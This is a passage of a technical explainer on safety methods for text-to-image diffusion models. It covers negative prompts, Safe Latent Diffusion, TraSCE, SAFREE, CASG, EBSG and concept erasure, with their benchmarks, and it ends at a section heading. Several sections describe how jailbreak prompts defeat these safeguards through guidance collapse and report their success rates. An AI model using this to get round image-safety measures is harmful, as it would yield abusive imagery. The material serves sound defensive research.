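# Three ways to stop image generators from making unsafe pictures: preference training, concept erasure and guidance during sampling

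## How a prompt becomes a picture, and where safety can be added

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Much of the research on making such models safer uses Stable Diffusion, a family of models whose weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine what a model does) anyone can download. Stable Diffusion can draw pornography and gore because its training data contained them. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, trace that data to LAION-2B-en, a collection of 2.32 billion English image-caption pairs from the web. The collection's creators labelled material they suspected of being inappropriate but left it in, and Stable Diffusion's developers chose not to exclude it.

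The effects also appear when users request nothing unsafe. Schramowski and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with a nationality followed by the word "body" for 50 countries and generated 100 images for each. On average, 35% of the images showed nudity, rising to over 75% for Japan. About 90% of the 100 training images closest to "japanese body" were explicit.

### From noise to image

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which means that it makes pictures by removing noise. During training, developers take an image, mix in random noise at a random level, and have a neural network predict the noise they added. This network is the denoiser. Training adjusts its weights to shrink the average squared error of the prediction:

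$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here ε is the noise added to the image, z_t is the noisy image at noise level t, c is the prompt in numerical form, and ε_θ is the prediction of that noise by a denoiser with weights θ.

To make a picture, the program starts from pure noise. The denoiser predicts the noise, the program subtracts a portion of that prediction, and the slightly cleaner result goes back into the denoiser. In 2022, Stable Diffusion typically took about 50 rounds. The starting noise contains no picture, so whatever appears in the end comes from the predictions. Keeping something out of the picture requires changing those predictions, either directly or by changing the denoiser's weights.

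In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues greatly reduced the computation needed by running the process on compressed images instead of pixels. They first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers (the latent) and expands it again. The denoiser works only on the latent. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes the parts of the resulting system. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, the denoiser cleans up the latent guided by these vectors, and a decoder turns the finished latent into an image. The text encoder typically comes from CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million images and captions from the web so that an image and its own caption receive similar vectors.

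The words reach the denoiser through cross-attention. At several of its layers, each region of the latent produces a query vector, and each piece of the prompt produces a key vector and a value vector. The layer then computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values and d is the length of the query and key vectors. The better a region's query matches a word's key, the more of that word's value flows into the region. *From Noise to Nuance* (2024), a review of image generators, calls this a soft alignment between the text and parts of the picture. With the prompt "a kite over a beach", one part of the latent might draw mostly on "kite" and another mostly on "beach".

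Some of what appears in a picture does not come through cross-attention. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) compared two similar images of cars, only one of which came from a prompt containing the word "car". The cross-attention layers contributed to the car only when the prompt named it, while other layers contributed in both images.

### Classifier-free guidance

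Feeding the prompt to the denoiser is usually not enough to make the image follow it closely. The standard remedy comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they dropped the label describing the image at random, so that one network learned to predict noise both with and without a description. Text-to-image models do the same with prompts. At every sampling step the program obtains both predictions and combines them:

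$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\big]$$

The first term is the unprompted prediction. The bracketed term is the difference the prompt makes, and the guidance scale s multiplies it. Ho and Salimans wrote the same rule as (1 + w) times the prompted prediction minus w times the unprompted one, which is the formula above with s = 1 + w.

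At a scale of 0 the prompt has no effect, and at 1 the result is the ordinary prompted prediction. *Generative Models* (2026) explains that a scale above 1 also pushes the result away from the unprompted prediction. For example, if the unprompted prediction for one number in the latent is 0.2 and the prompted one is 0.3, a scale of 7.5 gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95, far beyond either. Ho and Salimans found that stronger guidance improved individual samples but made them less diverse.

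The bracket matters for safety because the program can compute the difference from the no-prompt prediction for any text, including a description of unwanted content. It can then subtract that difference instead of adding it as usual.

### Three places to intervene

Sampling-time guidance changes the formula and leaves the weights unchanged. Safe Latent Diffusion, the best-known example, adds a third prediction based on a text listing unsafe content and steers the image away from that content as it forms.

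Concept erasure changes the weights, so that the model no longer produces a named concept under ordinary sampling. Gandikota and colleagues do this by further training of the denoiser, with a short text description of the concept and no additional images. (Kim and Qi use the term more widely and count sampling-time methods as erasure too. In the narrower sense it covers only changes to the weights.)

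Preference optimization also changes the weights, but it learns from examples. Developers prepare unsafe-safe pairs, two similar images of which only one has the harmful content, and train the model to make the safe image more likely and the unsafe one less likely. They measure both changes against a reference model, a frozen copy of the original. *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024) and *AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) brought this approach to image safety. AlignGuard trains a LoRA, a small set of added low-rank weights, instead of the full network. Developers can then merge the LoRA into the network.

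This division still fits current work. In October 2026, *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* compared preference-based, zero-shot and fine-tuning methods under one protocol, on newer models that need only a few denoising steps. To remove nudity, its preference-based methods all learned from the same 800 pairs of prompts. Only one prompt in each pair contained the nudity-specific words.

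A company that runs a model on its own servers can also screen prompts before generation and images after it. But once the weights and code are public, users can switch these filters off, as Gandikota and colleagues point out about the image filter that came with the first Stable Diffusion.

### Measuring unsafe output

Most comparisons of these methods use I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a benchmark that Schramowski and colleagues built from real users' prompts. They wrote 26 keywords and phrases, such as "bullying", "eating disorder" and "vandalism", to cover seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They searched for each one in Lexica, a collection of Stable Diffusion images and their prompts, and kept the prompts behind the top 250 images. After they removed duplicates, 4,703 prompts remained.

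Lexica's search compares the query with the images, so prompts entered I2P because of the pictures they had produced, not their wording. Most of the prompts are innocuously worded. The Perspective API, a standard toxicity classifier for text, rated only 1.5% of them as toxic, so a list of banned words would have blocked very few. Yet when Schramowski and colleagues generated ten images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022, their automatic test classed 39% of the images as inappropriate. The rate ranged from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking content.

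The automatic test combines two detectors. *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting, 2022) introduced the first, Q16. It is named after a question in a standard form for documenting datasets, which asks whether any of the data might be "offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety". Q16 uses CLIP with learned prompts that separate acceptable from unacceptable images. The examples came from a database of 2,941 images that 2,716 people had rated on a five-point scale from immoral to moral. Images with an average rating below 2.5 counted as inappropriate, and those above 3.5 served as counterexamples. The best version classified 96% of these images correctly in cross-validation. The raters took part in studies in the United States, so Q16 reflects one population's sense of what is offensive. It also errs on the side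 of flagging images.

The rated images included almost no explicit nudity, and Q16 does poorly on it. Schramowski and colleagues therefore added NudeNet, a nudity detector, and counted only exposed genitalia as a violation. An image counts as inappropriate if either detector flags it. The inappropriate probability (IP) is the share of images flagged, so a lower IP is safer. The 39% above is an IP of 0.39.

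How much a safety measure appears to help can depend on what a study counts. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 filtered explicit images out of the training data and trained again, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. Gandikota and colleagues ran the I2P prompts through both versions and counted images in which a nudity detector found exposed body parts: 796 for version 1.4 and 417 for version 2.0, a drop of nearly half. Measured by IP, however, the sexual category fell only from 0.35 to 0.29, and the overall figure barely changed, at 0.40. Five of the six categories the filter didn't target stayed level or got slightly worse. Violence, for example, rose from 0.43 to 0.44.

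### Measuring damage

A safety method can also make harmless pictures worse. To check for this, researchers usually generate images from the captions of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and compute two scores.

FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) measures how far a set of generated images lies from a set of real ones. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced it. They passed both sets through Inception, an image-recognition network, and took the mean m and covariance C of its internal features for the generated images, and m_w and C_w for the real ones. The squared distance is

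$$d^2 = \lVert m - m_w\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(C + C_w - 2(CC_w)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower FID is better. FID compares whole collections of pictures, so it can't be used to assess a single one. Its values also depend heavily on the set-up, so comparisons are mainly useful within one study. For unmodified Stable Diffusion, Schramowski and colleagues measured 14.43 using version 1.4 and the 30,000-image form of FID, while Liu and colleagues measured 69.77 using version 1.5 and 3,000 captions.

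CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its prompt. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) designed it in *CLIPScore* to grade captions for existing images, but research on image generators uses it to grade images generated from a given text. It takes CLIP's vectors for the image and the text and computes the cosine of the angle between them, which is larger when the vectors point in similar directions. The original version sets negative values to zero and multiplies the rest by 2.5, because cosines in practice ran only from about 0 to 0.4. Scores of around 30 in the safety literature evidently use a different scaling, so CLIPScores are also hard to compare across papers. The values also fall within a narrow range, and *Human-Grounded Calibration for Long-Text Image-Text Congruence in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that this hides partial mismatches between an image and a long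 text. If a model lost one detail of a long prompt, its score might barely change.

Nearly every stage of this research also uses CLIP, including Stable Diffusion's text encoder, the search that collected I2P, the Q16 detector and the quality score CLIPScore. If CLIP represents some kind of image poorly, Q16 and CLIPScore may well both give wrong results for it.

### Three criteria, and why the first is not enough

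The methods can be compared on three criteria. Suppression strength is how much a method lowers the rate of unsafe images on prompts that tend to produce them, usually measured as a fall in IP. Collateral damage is the loss of quality, prompt-following or harmless content that a method causes, which FID and CLIPScore partly measure. Ease of deployment covers the data and computing time a method needs beforehand, the time it adds to each image, and whether someone with the weights can undo it.

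Suppression strength alone doesn't show whether a safety method works. A model that answered every prompt with grey static would show no nudity or blood, so detectors looking for those things would pass it as safe. Liu and colleagues saw something close to this when they tested Unified Concept Editing (UCE), a concept-erasure method, on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They first had it erase 723 specific harmful concepts, many more than it could handle, and then fell back on erasing only the names of seven broad categories of harm. They measured IP on I2P and on CoProV2, their own set of unsafe prompts written by a language model.

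| Model | IP on CoProV2 | IP on I2P | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.51 | 0.36 | 69.77 | 33.52 |
| UCE, 7 categories erased | 0.33 | 0.30 | 72.01 | 32.01 |
| UCE, 723 concepts erased | 0.02 | 0.25 | 245.36 | 3.06 |

On CoProV2, only 2% of the last model's images were flagged, but its CLIPScore of 3.06 means that they had almost nothing to do with the prompts, and its FID had more than tripled. Liu and colleagues describe such models as collapsed and warn that a low IP may reflect the collapse. The detectors still flagged a quarter of the same model's images on I2P, so a collapsed model can score as safe on one set of prompts and not on another. FID is well suited to catching this kind of failure. When Heusel and colleagues blended increasing amounts of random noise into photographs of faces, FID rose at every step.

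## Steering away from unsafe content during sampling

Users can't reliably keep something out of a picture by saying so in the prompt. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2024) notes that Stable Diffusion's text encoder handles negation poorly. A request for a gentleman from the 1800s "without a mustache" almost always produces a man with one. Image programs therefore offer a second text box for a negative prompt, which lists what the picture should not contain. An operator can also use the negative prompt as a safety measure by filling it with a list of unsafe content.

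### Negative prompts

A negative prompt takes the place of the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance. Let ε_∅ be the denoiser's prediction without a prompt, ε_p its prediction with the user's prompt, and ε_u its prediction with the unsafe text. Ordinary guidance computes ε_∅ + s(ε_p − ε_∅). With a negative prompt, the program computes

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_u + s\,(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_u)$$

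Guidance now starts from the unsafe text and pushes away from it, so the picture moves away from unsafe content. At the common scale of 7.5, the formula becomes 7.5ε_p − 6.5ε_u.

This method needs no training and makes no more predictions per step than ordinary guidance. But it subtracts the unsafe prediction with the same weight from every number in the latent at every step, whether or not the picture is becoming unsafe.

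### Safe Latent Diffusion

Schramowski and colleagues designed Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) in 2022 to be more selective. SLD keeps the unprompted prediction as its starting point and adds the unsafe prediction as a third. The unsafe text is a list of 20 terms, from "hate, harassment, violence" to "brutality, cruelty", inspired by the content policies of commercial generators such as DALL-E. The program computes

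$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\varnothing + s\,\big[\epsilon_p - \epsilon_\varnothing - \gamma\big], \qquad \gamma = \mu\,(\epsilon_u - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

The term γ is the safety guidance. It points from "no prompt" towards the unsafe text, and the formula subtracts it. The factor μ sets how much to subtract, separately for each number in the latent:

$$\mu = \begin{cases}\min\big(1,\; s_S\,|\epsilon_p - \epsilon_u|\big) & \text{if } \epsilon_p - \epsilon_u < \lambda\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

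If the prompted prediction exceeds the unsafe one by the threshold λ or more, μ is 0 and SLD changes nothing. Below the threshold, μ is the size of the gap between the two predictions multiplied by a safety scale s_S, capped at 1. The safety scale is so large that μ works almost like a switch. At a scale of 1000, a gap of 0.001 is enough to bring μ to 1.

The paper's formula and the pseudo-code in its appendix both have "max" where the formula above has "min". This must be a misprint, because Schramowski and colleagues write that they clip the factor to avoid damaging the image, and that a larger safety scale only increases how many values end up at 1. With "max", the factor could never be less than 1 where it applies and could grow into the thousands.

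SLD has two further controls. During a warm-up period of δ steps, the program leaves out the safety guidance so that the overall composition can form. Momentum then strengthens the guidance wherever it keeps pushing in the same direction. The program keeps a running average ν of past safety guidance and adds a portion of it at each step:

$$\gamma_t = \mu\,(\epsilon_u - \epsilon_\varnothing) + s_m \nu_t, \qquad \nu_{t+1} = \beta_m \nu_t + (1-\beta_m)\,\gamma_t$$

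Momentum builds up during the warm-up as well, so a picture that starts out badly gets a stronger correction once the guidance begins.

### A worked example

This example uses a single number in the latent, with a guidance scale of 7.5, a safety scale of 1000, a threshold of 0.01 and no momentum. The unprompted prediction is 0 and the unsafe prediction is 0.05.

| Prompted prediction | Plain guidance | Negative prompt | SLD |
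|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.30 | −0.025 | −0.075 |
| 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.425 | 0.75 |

In the first row, the prompt and the unsafe text push the number to almost the same place. The gap is 0.04 − 0.05 = −0.01, which is below the threshold. Its absolute value times 1000 is 10, so SLD clips μ to 1 and gives 7.5 × (0.04 − 0.05) = −0.075. (With the misprinted "max", μ would be 10 and the result −3.45.) The negative prompt gives a similar result, 0.05 + 7.5 × (−0.01) = −0.025.

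In the second row, the prompted prediction is well above the unsafe one, so SLD leaves plain guidance unchanged, whereas the negative prompt cuts the value from 0.75 to 0.425. The main advantage of SLD's design is that it can correct one part of the latent without weakening the prompt elsewhere.

The selection is cruder than it appears in the table, because the threshold test compares signed numbers. Suppose every prediction in the example changes sign. In the first case the gap becomes −0.04 − (−0.05) = 0.01, which isn't below the threshold, so SLD makes no change even though the predictions for the prompt and the unsafe text are as close as before. In the second case the gap becomes −0.05, so SLD does make a change. SLD therefore leaves unchanged many numbers that a negative prompt would change, but those numbers aren't always harmless.

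### How well SLD works

Schramowski and colleagues offer four settings, from Weak to Max. They tested each on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by generating ten images for every I2P prompt. For comparison, they also used the same unsafe text as a negative prompt.

| Setting | Warm-up steps | Safety scale | Threshold | Momentum (s_m, β_m) | IP on I2P | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | – | – | – | – | 0.39 | 14.43 |
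| Negative prompt | – | – | – | – | 0.18 | not reported |
| SLD-Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | none | 0.29 | 15.81 |
| SLD-Medium | 10 | 1000 | 0.01 | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.19 | 16.90 |
| SLD-Strong | 7 | 2000 | 0.025 | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.13 | 18.28 |
| SLD-Max | 0 | 5000 | 1.0 | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.09 | 18.76 |

SLD-Max reduced the share of flagged images by more than three quarters. The true effect may be larger, since Schramowski and colleagues estimate that the detectors wrongly flag about as many images as they still flagged under Max. The Weak setting usually removes superficial blood splatters but not severe injuries. On prompts that would produce nudity, Medium tends to add something like a bikini, while the two stronger settings tend to add something closer to a dress.

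Schramowski and colleagues also say that negative prompts suppress unsafe content less well than SLD, but their figures support this only for Strong and Max. The negative prompt did about as well as Medium (0.18 against 0.19) and much better than Weak. They also object that negative prompts always change the picture substantially and use up a text box that people need for other purposes.

Max removes most of SLD's selectivity. With a threshold of 1.0, nearly every number in the latent passes the test, and there is no warm-up. If μ is 1 everywhere, the SLD formula without momentum reduces to ε_∅ + s(ε_p − ε_u), which is the negative-prompt formula except that it starts from ε_∅ instead of ε_u. Schramowski and colleagues observed that Max often changes images about as much as a negative prompt does.

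SLD also reduced the bias in pictures of people from different countries. Under the Strong setting, the share of nude images for "japanese body" fell from over 75% to 12%, and the average over 50 countries fell from 35% to 9.25%. The countries with the highest shares of nude images before SLD still tended to have the highest shares afterwards, with a rank correlation of 0.52.

FID, for which lower is better, rose steadily from 14.43 to 18.76, but a user study found no loss of quality. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared images made with and without SLD for prompts from DrawBench, a standard set for testing image generators. At every setting, they rated the SLD image as equal or better in 62% to 64% of comparisons for quality, and in 59% to 61% for match to the prompt. They therefore preferred the image made without SLD in more than a third of comparisons on both measures.

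### When a prompt imitates the unsafe text

Later work tests jailbreak prompts as well as I2P's ordinary user prompts. Jailbreak prompts are ones that people write, or optimize by computer, to get around a safety measure. Many are near-nonsense strings that never name the forbidden content.

Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024) explain in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* why jailbreak prompts defeat a negative prompt. If a jailbreak prompt makes the denoiser predict nearly the same noise as the unsafe text does, ε_p − ε_u is close to zero. The guidance term nearly disappears, leaving the starting point ε_u, which is the prediction for the content the operator wanted to avoid. Jain and colleagues call this guidance collapse. They measured the distance between the two predictions during sampling and found it below 1.0 in 39% of cases for jailbreak prompts, against 10%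 for harmless ones.

Their method, TraSCE, changes two things. It starts from the unprompted prediction instead:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\varnothing + s\,(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_u)$$

When the two predictions coincide, the model now draws whatever it would draw without a prompt. The second change adjusts the latent slightly at each step to bring the prompted and unsafe predictions even closer together, so that a suspicious prompt loses its remaining influence. The adjustment is weighted by exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the predictions. With σ = 1, the setting for nudity, the weight is 0.61 at a distance of 1 but only 0.01 at a distance of 3, so the adjustment has little effect on most harmless prompts.

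The table shows how often jailbreak prompts for nudity succeeded on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The prompts come from Ring-A-Bell, a collection with 95 prompts at each of three lengths.

| Method | 77 tokens | 38 tokens | 16 tokens | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 85% | 87% | 94% | 16.71 |
| SLD-Max | 23% | 33% | 42% | 28.75 |
| Standard negative prompt | 18% | 28% | 35% | 18.33 |
| Unprompted starting point | 4% | 11% | 12% | 18.59 |
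| Unprompted starting point and adjustment | 1% | 2% | 2% | 17.41 |

Changing the starting point accounts for most of the gain. The drawback is that some jailbreak prompts produce vague or incoherent pictures, though it is hard to define a good picture for a nonsensical prompt.

The plain negative prompt also beat every SLD setting on all the nudity benchmarks that Jain and colleagues used. On violence, however, 95% of jailbreak prompts succeeded against the negative prompt, compared with 50% against TraSCE and 40% against SLD-Max. Jain and colleagues used the Q16 detector to identify violence and treat these figures as only indicative.

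TraSCE also works on a newer architecture. On FLUX.1-dev, a 2024 model that uses a transformer as its denoiser, it reduced explicit detections on I2P from 605 to 10. However, TraSCE makes each image slower to produce.

### Pushing only when the unwanted content is likely

A negative prompt pushes equally hard throughout sampling, even if nothing unwanted is forming. Koulischer and colleagues derive a better rule from probability theory. Let p be the probability that the current noisy picture belongs to the unwanted kind. To sample only pictures of other kinds, a program should weight each picture by 1 − p. Taking the gradient of the logarithm of that weight gives a push away from the unwanted content with strength

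$$\lambda = \lambda_0\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where λ_0 is a constant. At p = 0.01 the push is about a hundredth of λ_0, at 0.5 it equals λ_0, and at 0.9 it is nine times as large.

The program has to estimate p during sampling. After each step, it compares the new latent with where the ordinary prediction and the prediction for unwanted content would each have put it. It raises p if the latent is closer to the unwanted-content result and lowers p if it is closer to the ordinary one. Because p starts low, the guidance stays weak until there is evidence of unwanted content. SLD's warm-up has a similar effect, but its length is the same for every picture.

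Koulischer and colleagues tested this on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, by removing one class at a time. For all four classes they report, when few forbidden images got through, their method preserved quality and the balance between the remaining classes better than negative prompts or SLD did.

The evidence for text-to-image models is much more limited. The test used five prompts on Stable Diffusion 2, including one for an English breakfast. With "an egg" as the negative prompt, both methods removed the egg. With an unrelated negative prompt about a skyline, the standard method still altered the picture, including a tea cup, while dynamic guidance left it almost unchanged. The test did not use a classifier to measure how reliably the unwanted objects disappeared, and none of the prompts concerned unsafe content.

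### Filtering the prompt's vectors

Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, remove unsafe meaning from the prompt's vectors before they reach the denoiser. Each vector stands for one token (a word or part of a word). The method has four parts:

1. **Define what is unsafe.** The program encodes phrases such as "Sexual Acts" and "Pornography". All weighted combinations of the resulting vectors form the unsafe subspace.
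2. **Find the risky tokens.** It leaves out one token at a time, averages the rest, and measures how far that average lies from the unsafe subspace. If leaving out a token increases the distance, that token was pulling the prompt towards unsafe content. The program flags a token when the distance is more than 1% above the average for the other tokens.
3. **Replace them.** It removes the part of each flagged vector that lies in the unsafe subspace, then projects the result back into the space spanned by the prompt's own vectors, so that the sentence stays coherent.
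4. **Limit the change.** It uses the filtered prompt for only some of the denoising steps, and more of them when filtering changed the prompt a lot. In those steps it also weakens some of the coarse features in the developing image.

The published formula for the number of filtered steps is 10 × sigmoid(1 − cos), where cos is the cosine similarity between the original and projected prompts. Across all possible values of cos, the sigmoid ranges from 0.50 to 0.88, so the rounded number of steps varies only between 5 and 9.

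In Yoon and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, SAFREE reduced the rate of nudity on I2P from 17.8% to 3.4%, while SLD-Max reduced it to 11.5%. SAFREE was less effective on MMA-Diffusion, a set of 1,000 jailbreak prompts, where the success rate fell from 95.7% to 58.5%. It also worked on newer models, lowering the success rate of another jailbreak set, P4D, from 71.5% to 27.1% on Stable Diffusion 3.

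Finding the risky tokens seems to matter more than how the program replaces them. When Yoon and colleagues blanked out the flagged tokens, 51.2% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts succeeded, compared with 59.7% when they used projection alone. Projection did slightly better on P4D and on image quality.

Jain and colleagues later tried to reproduce the full table of results and could not. In their run, between 36% and 56% of Ring-A-Bell prompts succeeded against SAFREE, compared with the 11.4% that Yoon and colleagues had reported. Part of the difference may come from the prompts, since Ring-A-Bell's creators released a new version between the two tests. SAFREE did better against MMA-Diffusion in the later test than in the earlier one, with 36.4% of prompts succeeding.

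### Steering away from several harms at once

A longer list of unsafe terms can weaken SLD's protection, as Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) show in *When Safety Collides*, a paper at the computer vision conference CVPR. SLD's standard text lists 20 terms covering seven categories of harm, on the assumption that a longer list protects more broadly. The researchers ran SLD-Max on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with different unsafe texts, using 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts from T2VSafetyBench, a benchmark originally made for video generators. The table gives the share of images flagged as harmful.

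| Unsafe text | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| All seven categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

Steering away from sexual content alone almost eliminated it, but when the text named all seven categories, nearly half the images were still harmful. Xiang and colleagues compared the directions in which the categories push the latent and found that some are nearly opposite, so their effects partly cancel when one text combines them.

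*When Safety Collides* also argues that avoiding one harm can increase another, because the "hate" text raised the harmful rate on sexual prompts from 67.2% to 72.4%. The evidence for this is weaker. In the paper's supplement, the rate barely moved with a more detailed list of keywords (67.2% to 67.4%) and fell slightly on Stable Diffusion 3 (51.0% to 50.2%). A long list of categories, however, weakened the protection in every test. On Stable Diffusion 3, the harmful rate for sexual prompts was 7.8% with the matching category and 18.2% with all seven. With SAFREE in place of SLD, the rates were 32.6% and 63.0%.

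This may help explain why a plain negative prompt beat SLD-Max on nudity in the tests by Jain and colleagues. Their negative prompt contained only words for nudity, while SLD's standard text covers a wide range of harms, from theft to cruelty.

Xiang and colleagues propose CASG, which applies SLD using only one category at each step. It makes a separate prediction for each of the seven categories, then selects the category whose direction, ε_u − ε_∅, has the highest cosine with the prompt's direction, ε_p − ε_∅. This requires several extra predictions per step. CASG reduced SLD's harmful rate from 25.2% to 9.8% on T2VSafetyBench and from 12.7% to 10.2% on I2P, with almost no change in FID or CLIPScore. Having the language model GPT-4o pick a category before sampling worked less consistently. It reduced the rate on T2VSafetyBench to 12.3% but raised it from 15.7% to 20.1% on another set of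 prompts.

Some of CASG's advantage depends on the exact wording of SLD's keyword list. In the supplement to *When Safety Collides*, replacing the keywords with synonyms lowered plain SLD's harmful rate on T2VSafetyBench from 25.2% to 14.8%, about two thirds of the improvement CASG had achieved. With the synonyms, CASG reached 10.6%. An operator may therefore get much of CASG's benefit by trying a few different wordings.

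### Steering parts of the picture towards something safe

The methods described so far push away from unsafe content without specifying what should replace it. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) adds a safe target and a map of where to apply it. Its method, EBSG, relies on a prepared pack of examples that divides a broad harm such as sexual content into families such as "naked body" and "sexual acts". Each family has unsafe keywords, example images and safe counterparts such as "clothed person".

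During sampling, the program first decides when to act. It computes the cosine between the prompt's direction and the direction of the broad harm, and once this passes a threshold, the guidance stays on. It then decides where to act, using cross-attention to find the regions that match each family's keywords or example images. Where families overlap, the best match gets the region. Finally, it changes the prediction in those regions:

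$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{guided}} + s_h \sum_f M_f \odot \big(d_f^{\text{safe}} - d_f^{\text{harm}}\big)$$

Here ε_guided is the result of ordinary guidance, M_f is the map for family f, and the two d terms are the directions towards that family's safe and harmful keywords. The scale s_h sets the strength.

Kil and colleagues graded the images with a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, instead of Q16 and NudeNet. It sorts images into safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe and irrelevant, so a collapsed picture no longer counts as safe. Its labels matched human judgements on 82.6% of items, with agreement ranging from 70% for harassment to 93% for sexual content. Their safety rate is lenient because it is the share of images labelled either safe or partly unsafe.

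On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the safety rate for jailbreak prompts from P4D was 25.2% without protection, 67.5% with SLD-Max, 70.9% with SAFREE and 97.4% with EBSG. EBSG's lead over SAFREE was smaller on MMA-Diffusion, at 84.2% against 75.4%. Kil and colleagues also took the 60 prompts that Q16 rated most harmful in each I2P category, and steered away from either the matching category alone or all seven together.

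| Method | Average safety rate, matching category only | Average safety rate, all seven at once |
|---|---|---|
| SLD-Max | 39.5% | 44.3% |
| SAFREE | 54.5% | 41.9% |
| EBSG | 73.6% | 73.1% |

The unprotected model scored 35.0%. SAFREE lost much of its benefit when it had to handle every category, while EBSG lost almost none, probably because it assigns each region of the picture to a single family. The results for SLD-Max only partly fit the account by Xiang and colleagues. With all seven categories, its safety rate fell for sexual and violent prompts, the two kinds they had tested, but rose for self-harm, shocking content and harassment. Its average rate also rose. A narrow text seems to work best for harms with an obvious appearance, such as nudity, while a broader list may give the denoiser more to steer away from when the harm is hard to picture, as with harassment.

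Kil and colleagues found that removing the timing test lowered EBSG's average from 73.6% to 63.8%, and merging the families into one direction per category lowered it to 67.6%. On Stable Diffusion 3, EBSG raised the I2P average from 41.2% to 65.0%, compared with 47.9% for SAFREE. EBSG requires more work in advance than a negative prompt. To cover a new kind of content, the operator needs a new pack of examples and some calibration, rather than a few words.

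## Editing a concept out of the weights

Sampling-time guidance is a separate step in the program, so anyone who runs an image generator on their own computer can leave it out. Concept erasure builds the protection into the weights. Kim and Qi's general recipe is to make the edited model's prediction for the unwanted concept match the original model's prediction for something else. The methods differ in what they substitute for the concept, which weights they change and how they find the new values.

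### Training negative guidance into the weights

Gandikota and colleagues published Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) in 2023. They started from the distribution of images that the original model produces and defined a new one in which images of the unwanted concept are rarer:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here x is an image, c is the concept, θ* are the original weights and θ are the new ones. P(c | x) is the probability that x shows the concept. Dividing by P(c | x) makes an image less likely the more clearly it shows the concept, and η sets the strength of this penalty.

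A denoiser can't learn from this formula directly, so Gandikota and colleagues rewrote it with Bayes' rule, P(c | x) = P(x | c) P(c) / P(x). Substituting this, taking logarithms and then taking the gradient with respect to the image gives

$$\nabla \log P_\theta(x) = \nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x) - \eta\,\big[\nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x \mid c) - \nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x)\big]$$

P(c) drops out because it doesn't depend on the image. Each gradient is a score, the direction in which a small change to the image raises its probability fastest. In a diffusion model, the predicted noise equals the score of the noisy image times a negative factor that depends only on the noise level. The factor is the same in every term, so it cancels, and noise predictions can replace the scores:

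$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) \leftarrow \epsilon^*_\varnothing - \eta\,\big(\epsilon^*_c - \epsilon^*_\varnothing\big)$$

The right side uses the original model's predictions without a prompt (ε*_∅) and with the concept's name as the prompt (ε*_c). The bracketed term is the concept's residual, which is how much the prediction changes when the prompt names the concept. The training target is the no-prompt prediction minus η times this residual, which is classifier-free guidance with a scale of −η.

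For example, suppose that for one number in the latent, the model predicts 0 with no prompt and 0.05 for the prompt "nudity". The target is 0 − 1 × 0.05 = −0.05 at strength 1 and −0.15 at strength 3. After training at strength 1, the model predicts about −0.05 for "nudity". If the no-prompt prediction stays at 0, ordinary guidance at a scale of 7.5 multiplies this to −0.375, where the original model would have given +0.375, so guidance now pushes the picture away from the concept instead of strengthening it.

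At each training step, the model being edited partly denoises a latent with "nudity" as the prompt. A frozen copy of the original model makes the two predictions used to compute the target for that latent, and training moves the edited model's prediction towards that target. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 steps, using one latent per step.

### Which layers to change

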